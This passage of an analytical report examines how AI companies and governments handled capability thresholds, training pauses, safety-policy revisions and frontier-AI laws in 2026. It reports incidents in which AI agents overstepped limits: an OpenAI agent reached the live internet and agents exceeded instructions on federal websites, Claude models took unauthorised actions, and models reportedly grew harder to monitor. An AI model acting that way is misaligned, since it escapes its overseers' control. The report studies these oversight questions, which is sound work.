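Anthropic announced its own finding in the prospectus for its sale of shares. Zinner compares three versions of the relevant passage:

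- On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards.
- On November 2, it added that this had already happened to it in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On November 10, it stated that it had met the threshold, based on expected progress and future models.

The last statement came nearly four months after the date by which METR thought the company might have crossed the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The news may have appeared first in documents for investors partly because companies can be sued over misleading prospectuses.

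Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. The policy describes what the company plans to do at this stage:

- record critical AI development work, and use AI to search for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or by the AI systems themselves;
- carry out ambitious security research;
- assess its models' alignment systematically, partly by studying their inner workings;
- become better at finding jailbreaks than all the outsiders in its reward programme combined;
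- describe its progress in Risk Reports, which outside reviewers examine.

These plans would take a lot of work, but most have no obvious point at which an outsider could say Anthropic had failed to carry them out. The policy's promise of delay applies only if a single model crosses the threshold. Anthropic had judged that its newest released model did not, so it could announce that it had met the threshold without accepting that the promise applied.

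Four days before the announcement, Cotra (2026) had concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. She also argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger change inside the company. Progress comes from computing power as well as better methods, so methods would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. In a simple model where researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour would have to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. If she is roughly right, a company that waits for overall progress to double will already depend heavily on AI for its research.

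Zinner objects that nobody outside the company can check a finding based on expectations. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and it had METR withhold its forecasts. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation at all but thinks Congress should demand the full report. Both points are fair. When a threshold includes expected progress, the timing of the warning depends on the company's private forecasts.

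### Pauses after incidents

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in training reached the public internet, although it was supposed to work offline. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and reviewers received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI stopped that training run. It later extended the pause to all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models, announced the extension on September 25, and ended the pause on October 1.

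The July break-in was more serious, yet the September pause covered more kinds of work than the two-week pause in reinforcement learning. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. Once that proved false, the company no longer had a valid written argument for continuing. The safety case therefore worked somewhat like a trigger, though OpenAI cited the failed assumption, not a rule requiring a pause.

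Publicity may also have affected the timing. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI announced the wider pause hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites during the summer. OpenAI was not responding to a government order, and President Trump said that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

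Anthropic was slower to disclose its own pauses. On August 19, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic revealed that it had paused training in some environments after its Claude models took unauthorised actions. It wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the sealed-off environments where models run. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

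Both companies specified how these interruptions would end more clearly than what should start one. OpenAI would resume only after confirming that the gap was closed and running further simulated attacks. Anthropic's reassigned teams had to meet set security criteria. An incident gives a company a specific fault to repair, so the company can say when the work is finished more easily than it could for a general capability such as speeding up research.

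### Anthropic's delay of November 30

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model first learns from a very large body of data. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

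Eadicicco reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development. Amodei gave a similar reason for the training delay. He wrote that the company had decided the next generation required "a higher standard of alignment and security" than it then had, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He also wrote that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had caused the delay.

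The threshold may have contributed. Anthropic had announced only 20 days earlier that it had met the threshold, and one of the measures in the essay addresses the same risk. Under that measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research that could make later models more capable. But Amodei attributed the training delay to the new standard, and Anthropic's policy lets it pause whenever it chooses, so the best-supported explanation is that executives used their discretion.

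They were also under pressure. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months, and more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Nolan also mentions that rumours of a breakthrough against encryption spread just before the essay appeared, but Anthropic had probably already decided on the delay. None of this shows that Amodei's explanation is false.

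The delay was more than symbolic, since Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Its shares still rose about 7% after the announcement, which suggests investors did not expect the delay to do much damage.

Amodei measured the six-week delay against Anthropic's position in the race, and called it "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, measures it against the time researchers may need to solve the problem, and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China.

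### How far the thresholds changed behaviour

Astra is the only one of these cases in which a capability threshold visibly stopped development work. OpenAI had a definition it could test fairly directly, a single model to apply it to, and security measures it could impose the next day. Anthropic's research threshold had none of these advantages, and by early December the company had not attributed any pause to it.

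Anthropic also held a model back without a threshold that required it. It revealed Mythos in April 2026 but kept it from the public until June, partly because the model was so good at getting around cybersecurity defences (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Anthropic's policy sets no threshold for cyberattacks, an omission that Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls odd. The Astra case suggests that a threshold can still make restraint faster and more specific, though OpenAI might well have acted anyway so soon after the Hugging Face incident.

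Thresholds may have a larger effect before they are reached than after. Anthropic and OpenAI had their biology safeguards ready when they needed them, much as banks hold extra capital to stay clear of a limit. Such preparation gets little attention, so counting only pauses and announcements probably underestimates what the written rules achieved.

The same list may also make the companies look better than they should, because they control most of the evidence. OpenAI chose which of Astra's test results to publish. Anthropic gave METR unusual access but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is a legitimate concern, particularly for anyone who wants AI development to slow down, but the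 redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgement.

Anthropic could have vetoed another METR review, which covered Anthropic's analysis of misaligned AI. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they did not change any conclusion. METR (2026) disclosed that Anthropic also had the chance to edit the summary of METR's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1.

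Outside review has nevertheless found errors. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February report on automated research and found its evidence inadequate. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that appeared after the report. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

The table leaves out any case that never became public, and no reviewer can correct for that. A company may have crossed a threshold without noticing, or noticed and not announced it. The first possibility is realistic, because Anthropic has admitted that it once recognised an acceleration only afterwards.

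## Why companies loosen their commitments, and proposals for shared ones

Anthropic's executives delayed training in November 2026 by choice, because by then the company's written policy required a delay in only two situations. Until February 24, 2026, the policy had implied a much broader commitment. Anthropic had told the public that it would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low, which GovAI takes to mean that the company would pause if it believed the risk was too high.

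### How Anthropic's promise changed

In the first version of the policy, from September 2023, Anthropic explicitly committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its safety procedures. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but deliberately left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, so the commitment was vaguest for the most dangerous models.

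There was also an escape clause, which at first covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Anthropic broadened it in the second version, allowing itself to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate. GovAI points out that this made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle.

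| Date | Some of the changes |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | An early sign that a model could copy itself and survive on its own now led to more testing, not automatically to stronger safeguards. Full evaluations could be six months apart instead of three. |
| March 2025 | Anthropic added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes. It dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. |
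| May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. |
| February 2026 | Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the general promise to pause. |
| April–August 2026 | Anthropic clarified and then narrowed the threshold for automated research, and rewrote the one for novel weapons. |

Not all of these changes loosened the policy, but the one in May 2025 did, and it took effect eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to need ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic argued that amateurs were more likely to get dangerous help by jailbreaking a model than by stealing it, and that few employees therefore posed a relevant threat. This argument is reasonable for biological weapons, but an outsider cannot tell whether the company relaxed the standard because of the argument or the deadline.

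In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. It would keep its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. For automated research, it recommended that every developer make a strong argument that not even its chief executive could use the models to cause a catastrophe, but did not promise to do so itself. Protection against theft by most state-backed hackers also became a recommendation.

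Anthropic also dropped a lower research threshold, which a model would have crossed by fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher. The company had promised to explain at that point how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels.

In return, Anthropic promised regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it says are not "hard commitments". Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on October 6, 2026, almost three months early, the company met its goal of matching outside jailbreak hunters. Anthropic set the goal and judged whether it had been met, but the goal had a deadline and a fairly definite test.

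The August 2026 Risk Report lists two rewritten thresholds, one for automated research and one for novel biological and chemical weapons. The February version of the weapons threshold covered any significant help to, for example, a moderately funded team with expert support, if the weapon could do far more damage than COVID-19. According to Mowshowitz, the new threshold covers only models that can substitute for scarce human expertise. He agrees that this is the main danger but worries about ignoring the others. For instance, a model that made existing experts much faster might have crossed the old threshold but not the new one.

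### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act. But its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed one, and a company that is unsure itself has "a weak external case" for asking others to act. Governments also moved more slowly than Anthropic had expected, and had shifted their focus to competitiveness and economic growth. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, wrote that the company had "misjudged what the environment would look like".

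Some of the safeguards were also beyond what any single company could implement alone. RAND considers its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible" to meet and thinks meeting it will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its upper safety levels to be easy to reach, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

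As its last reason, Anthropic argues that if one developer stops to build safeguards while others carry on without them, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The security argument is the strongest, because no company can keep a promise that depends on a government's help. But it does not justify dropping the pause, since the original policy already required stopping if safeguards were not ready. The case against stopping therefore depends on the argument about rivals. That argument holds only if the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier, a claim that is hard to test and that any leading developer could make about itself. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in November suggests that a company can manage a short slowdown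 on its own, but not that it could stop for years.

### The incentive not to declare

If reaching a threshold triggers demanding requirements, a company also has a reason to avoid finding that its model has reached it. GovAI reports that Anthropic gave this as another justification for rewriting its policy. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds could have meant very expensive safeguards or a pause.

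In the earlier example, a halt costs 10 and a dangerous model causes an average loss of 20. A company that would bear only a fifth of that loss would lose 4 on average, so it would be worse off halting even if it were certain the model was dangerous. Even honest staff may sincerely look for reasons to doubt an alarming result, and they will find plenty if the threshold is loosely worded.

The announcements of 2025 and 2026 fit this explanation. Anthropic acted on a suspicion when it adopted its biology safeguards, which were ready to use. OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level and, in the same statement, called its safeguards sufficient. Anthropic declared that it had met its research threshold only after removing its general promise to pause. Good preparation could explain the first two cases equally well, so the pattern is only suggestive.

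Anthropic's remedy was to reduce what it must do when it finds that it has crossed a threshold. This should make its reports more candid, and Mowshowitz, who was sceptical of them at first, now credits the company with revealing alarming facts that it did not have to disclose. But the finding also changes less when it requires less of the company. The remedy also did not lead to a prompt declaration, if METR is right that Anthropic may have crossed its research threshold by July. The alternative is to keep the consequences and have someone who does not bear them make the finding.

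### The charge of a broken promise

Many people had understood the old policy as binding, and Mowshowitz collects their complaints in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. When a critic wrote that Anthropic had not made clear when it would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the document. Oliver Habryka, who runs the internet forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Odysseus, so that it could not give in to temptation later. Some said the company was ready to pause if it could not keep out state-backed hackers.

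Hubinger says in his defence that he only described where the lines were and did not promise that they would stay there. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. But people do not usually call something a commitment if they expect to drop it when it becomes hard to keep, and Anthropic benefited from being trusted. Ruben Bloom, another critic, says employees first reassured him that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, then pointed to the scaling policy instead when that assurance lapsed.

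Few of these critics want the old policy back. Habryka thinks it was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also thinks the company should be held to account for breaking its word. Mowshowitz agrees, and thinks announcing the change is much better than quietly altering the text just before a release.

Their more general point is that a rule binds its author very little if the author can rewrite it. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect. The policy requires no waiting period like the two-year delay Kydland and Prescott suggested for monetary rules, so the company can change a rule to avoid a decision it already sees coming.

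Such a rule can still influence what a company does. Anthropic says the old policy pushed it to build better filters, and a company that has to explain each change in public may make fewer of them. Mowshowitz expects developers to treat thresholds as serious but not literal. He thinks they will change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and will act on an obviously dangerous model even if it hasn't crossed one. In that case, the thresholds would mostly reflect executives' judgment and seldom restrain it.

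A company can also weaken a commitment without changing its wording. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models had reached dangerous thresholds. The report appeared within two weeks of OpenAI announcing that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. Bilge's group, ControlAI, campaigns against superintelligent AI. OpenAI evidently kept some capacity to make such assessments, since it reached a finding on Astra on September 1.

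Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who reviewed the February rewrite for GovAI, disliked it at first but later viewed it more favorably. They still believe that dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also think a pause would have been a credible warning, and that a report in which Anthropic concludes the risk is too high and then justifies going ahead will not get the same reaction. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, partly because of the escape clause.

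GovAI's reviewers compare three options Anthropic had. It could have kept its promise, stopped, and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause when the time came, which would have tempted it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which GovAI prefers. The reviewers worry most that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding anything like the Risk Reports. They also think that if the problem is competition, Anthropic should lobby harder for regulation than it has.

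They are probably right that candour is better than a promise nobody means to keep, but the escape clause does not make the old and new policies equivalent. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and needed a reason to lower them. For its most capable models, it now starts from weaker safeguards and has to raise them only if it has evidence about its rivals. That evidence is hard to get, so the change of default matters.

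### Why each company waits for the others

OpenAI's framework also has an escape clause for when a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must still protect its models better than the rival does, but this ties its minimum to the least careful competitor, and that minimum would be very low if the competitor had almost no safeguards.

A simple game shows why companies want such clauses. Two developers, A and B, each have a model that needs better safeguards. Each can wait until the safeguards are ready or continue without them. The numbers are invented and rate each outcome first for A, then for B.

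| | B holds back | B presses on |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A presses on** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by pressing on and 3 by holding back. If B presses on, A gets 1 by pressing on and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by pressing on, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both press on and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

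Pressing on is worth 1 more than holding back in either column, so any penalty above 1 would make holding back the better choice. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, the penalty has to be above 2.

Without a penalty, each company could promise to hold back for as long as the other does, but each has to be able to see what the other is doing. Suppose they collect these payoffs every month for a year, and that once A catches B cheating, neither holds back for the rest of the year. B gets 36 over the year if it keeps the agreement. If it cheats from the start and A notices after t months, B gets 4 a month until then and 1 a month afterwards, or 12 + 3t in all. B therefore gains from cheating only if it can hide it for more than eight months.

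This deal is weakest in the last month, when B gains 1 by cheating and A has no time to respond. A developer that expects to gain a decisive lead soon is in a similar position, so such promises may fail just when the models become most dangerous.

The payoffs could also change. If executives came to believe that pressing on alone was dangerous even for the winner, the 4 might fall to 2, and each company would then prefer to hold back if it trusted the other to do so. Anthropic's promise to match the safeguards of careful competitors would work well then, but it does little if one rival is determined to press on. A company in third place might be, because it gains more from a race than from a truce that keeps it third. Only a law, or something valuable offered in return, would probably hold that company back.

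### Proposals for shared limits

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatories, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a Google vice president for AI safety. The statement asked the US government to back international work on technical and institutional tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. Leo Gao of OpenAI gave the reason in a comment: "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

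The signatories asked for the ability to slow down but did not call for a slowdown. They did not specify a threshold, an acceptable pace or who would decide when to slow down, and they did not commit their employers to anything. This vagueness probably helped get so many employees of competing companies to sign. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing the slowdown mechanisms before the government gets involved.

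Amodei took up the theme in a September essay, which preceded the one announcing Anthropic's training delay. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, partly supported the calls for pacing. According to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, but said that pacing does not mean stopping innovation. He also warned against concentrating power over AI in a few hands, which is a serious objection to any limit that the leading companies write for themselves.

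The leading AI companies are trying to write a shared commitment. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the body would be based on the self-regulator that oversees American brokers. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* adds that the companies hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. The brokers' self-regulator works largely because American law requires most brokers to join and a federal agency supervises it. An AI developer that disliked the new body's standards could stay out.

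OpenAI has also asked for binding rules. In September it called on Congress to require independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations that a model must pass before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Later that month, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposed common measurements and reporting procedures across countries. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* defines pacing as collective action by developers combined with government measures that "shift incentives", both of which are missing from the game above. It leaves concrete proposals for pacing to a later paper.

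By early October, some people in the field were discussing a cap on intelligence itself. Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, found calls for one to be the talk of a conference of AI executives, officials and non-profit leaders in Berkeley. On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, endorsed a version of the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed two principles:

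- Developers should agree on "evolving limits" to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow.
- Before passing each successive threshold, a developer should have to demonstrate that its safeguards are sufficient.

Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to say the same. They argued that cautious companies fall behind without shared rules, and said OpenAI's pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost".

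To measure progress they suggest perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a text has N words and the model gave the i-th word a probability of pᵢ just before seeing it, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A lower perplexity means that a model predicts text better. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a model that gives every correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. In practice, models predict fragments of words. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's scores a week earlier.

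Perplexity has advantages as a trigger because it is a single number, takes little compute to measure, and leaves less room for argument than a phrase such as "significantly help". But companies would have to test on the same text and make sure that no model had already seen it in training. Perplexity also misses much of the improvement that comes after a model has learned to predict text, when developers train it to solve problems or let it think for longer, so a developer could respect a perplexity limit and still make its models more capable in those ways. As with the biology tests, nobody knows which score corresponds to danger. These faults matter less if developers use perplexity only alongside other tests, which *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) says is the intention.

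The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI did not say what level it would set, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, the Canadian education researcher Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that "there are no limits".

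That is slightly unfair, because the second principle puts the burden of proof on the developer, and OpenAI had already worked that way with Astra. But if developers also judge the proof, each can find its own safeguards sufficient. With no inspector and no penalty, the proposal would not change the payoffs in the table.

Other opponents reject the aim. One AI researcher, who writes as davidad, argued after Anthropic's February rewrite that voluntary slowdowns had made sense in 2024 as steps towards an international agreement. He thought such an agreement was no longer plausible, and that "racing is the right move" for most people now alive as well as for profit. His argument depends on that political forecast. The July statement, the planned standards body and OpenAI's later proposal all came after he wrote, and suggest that companies are more willing to coordinate than he assumed. They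 do not yet show that governments are, and President Trump's refusal in September to slow AI development is evidence for davidad's view.

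## What governments monitor and what the law requires

AI companies have proposed limits for themselves, but no one inspects their compliance or penalizes breaches. Governments could do both. Britain and the United States have state bodies that test frontier models. A Californian law has applied to the largest developers since January 2026, and since August the European Union has been able to fine developers and have a model taken off its market. But none of these governments has publicly committed to a particular action in response to a particular test result.

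### Who tests the models and who gets the results

Britain's AI Security Institute shares its findings with developers and ministers and publishes some of them. Bengio and colleagues write the *International AI Safety Report* mainly for governments, but nobody is required to respond to the report or to the institute's findings.

The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. In May 2026 the department announced that the center would test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, and that it had renegotiated older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Companies take part voluntarily. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the older agreements did not provide for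 public transparency about the tests.

The center published some reviews of AI models until officials reportedly told it in June to pause them (Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal). By November it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but no permanent leader. Its annual budget of $10 million is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the administration had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could mute findings to suit the industry, while others expect the center to gain prominence and perhaps money. Foresight units with powerful sponsors faced a similar trade-off, but their readers could at least judge the reports for themselves.

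President Trump's executive order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), provides for a capability threshold but no mandatory response when a model crosses it. It directs officials to build a classified test of models' cyberattack skills and set the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, then decides which models are "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, but the order creates no licence or permit, so the developer can decline.

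The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets and applies the standard, so no outside expert can catch its errors. The administration finalised the voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### When governments changed a company's decision

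Government testers have led companies to fix specific faults. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found two security flaws in ChatGPT agent, which the company fixed within one business day. Flaws like these have a clear remedy that an engineer can carry out with little effort. But if testers find that a model has become dangerously capable, the company may need to delay the whole product.

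In June 2026 the American government held back products from two companies, one of which was Anthropic. Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against misuse, the government put both models under export controls. These barred foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that Anthropic had no way to enforce the ban and withdrew Fable 5 completely. By the end of the month the company had restored limited access to Mythos, after the commerce secretary praised its progress in working with the government.

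The White House then asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first. This was the first time the White House had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed to what it called a "short-term step". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive testing but disliked "the government picking the customers", teiss reported.

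A government can evidently interrupt a release within days without an AI-specific law, but these cases are weaker evidence that monitoring changes decisions. The Congressional Research Service mentions the Anthropic model's advanced cyber capabilities, and Axios mentions security concerns about GPT-5.6, but neither identifies a test result or threshold that led to the decision. Officials seem to have used their discretion, as Anthropic's executives did in November.

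Investors and executives quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) wanted rules instead of case-by-case decisions, though one founder warned that companies might game any benchmark in the rules. Two security evaluations had found that Chinese systems matched the best American models at cybersecurity. If those findings are right, delaying American models may have protected the public less than officials hoped.

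### Three laws for frontier developers

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act impose duties on companies that build the most capable models. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those training models with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Much the same, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | All providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most advanced |
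| What they publish or report | Framework, transparency reports, incidents, and confidential summaries of risks from internal use | Framework, disclosures and incidents | Summary of training data; for advanced models, also risk assessments and serious incidents |
| What starts a duty | A release, an incident or a scheduled summary | A release or an incident | Work on an advanced model, a release, an incident or an official request |
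| Can a capability finding stop a release? | Only if the developer has promised this | Only if the developer has promised this | Yes, under the provider's own criteria or by a Commission decision |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2, 2026 |

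California's legislators weakened SB 53 before passing it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million, excused false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. The attorney general enforces the law, and the state's Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports and the summaries of internal risk. The law exempts these documents from public records requests, according to the California Legislature.

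New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law. The amendments cut penalties by 90% (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident (The Machine Herald's *New York Finalizes the RAISE Act*, 2026), while California allows 15 days in most cases. The state's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to make rules (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026), so New York's requirements could become stricter than California's.

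For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that revenue, and the share shrinks as the company grows. Even the combined fines for several violations would be small next to the value of launching a leading model a month early. A European fine grows with the company's turnover. Christoph calculates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026) that 3% of turnover would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, which owns Google.

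The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents from a provider, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the provider to reduce a risk. In the most serious cases, it can make the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A panel of 60 independent scientists advises the office and can alert it to systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. The office may evaluate the model after such an alert but does not have to.

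The European Commission (2026) prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and can use formal powers if these are not enough. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after gaining its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, and how much access they give to outside evaluators (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then fine the company.

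In September, a Commission spokesman told a journalist who asked about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, observes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with actual incidents. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that two months later the Commission was still seeking information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how many incidents had occurred, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

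Four months is too short to conclude that the Commission will not use its stronger powers. Christoph notes that in its first year of enforcing a separate law on large online platforms, the Commission promptly opened several investigations but imposed no fines in the early cases. However, the AI Office has a small team for the most advanced models and few qualified evaluators to call on.

### Having a framework, following it and meeting a standard

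A developer can ignore its safety framework, or follow it and still release a dangerous model if the requirements are too weak.

Both American state laws require large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Davis Polk (2026) summarises New York's requirement as a duty to "implement, publish, and adhere to" one. Company policies in 2023 were voluntary, but a state can now fine a company for failing to follow its own framework.

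But each company still decides what to promise. A company that has said it will stop development at a certain level of capability breaks the law if it carries on, while one that has said only that it will consider stopping can legally continue after considering it. This gives companies' lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording, so the law may discourage the precise commitments that would make it most useful.

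A company can also choose which document the law applies to. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), alongside its Preparedness Framework. The new document is the company's official framework under California's law and a public summary of its framework under the EU's Code. In it, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. Its top tier for cyberattacks closely matches the Critical level in the Preparedness Framework, but it does not repeat that framework's explicit promise to halt development at that level. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework covers practices that sometimes go beyond the law. California could probably enforce the promise about deployment, but would find it harder to enforce the promise to halt development.

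Neither state sets a level of safety that a model must meet. A stricter Californian bill, SB 1047, would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

The EU comes closer to setting its own standard. Providers of the most advanced models must assess and mitigate systemic risks, but the law sets no required test score or acceptable probability of disaster. Under the Code, providers write their own risk tiers and first judge for themselves whether a risk is acceptable. The Commission can overrule them if it decides they have not done enough, but a model stays on the market until an official decides otherwise. American banking law has the opposite default for critically weak banks.

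### One test result under each law

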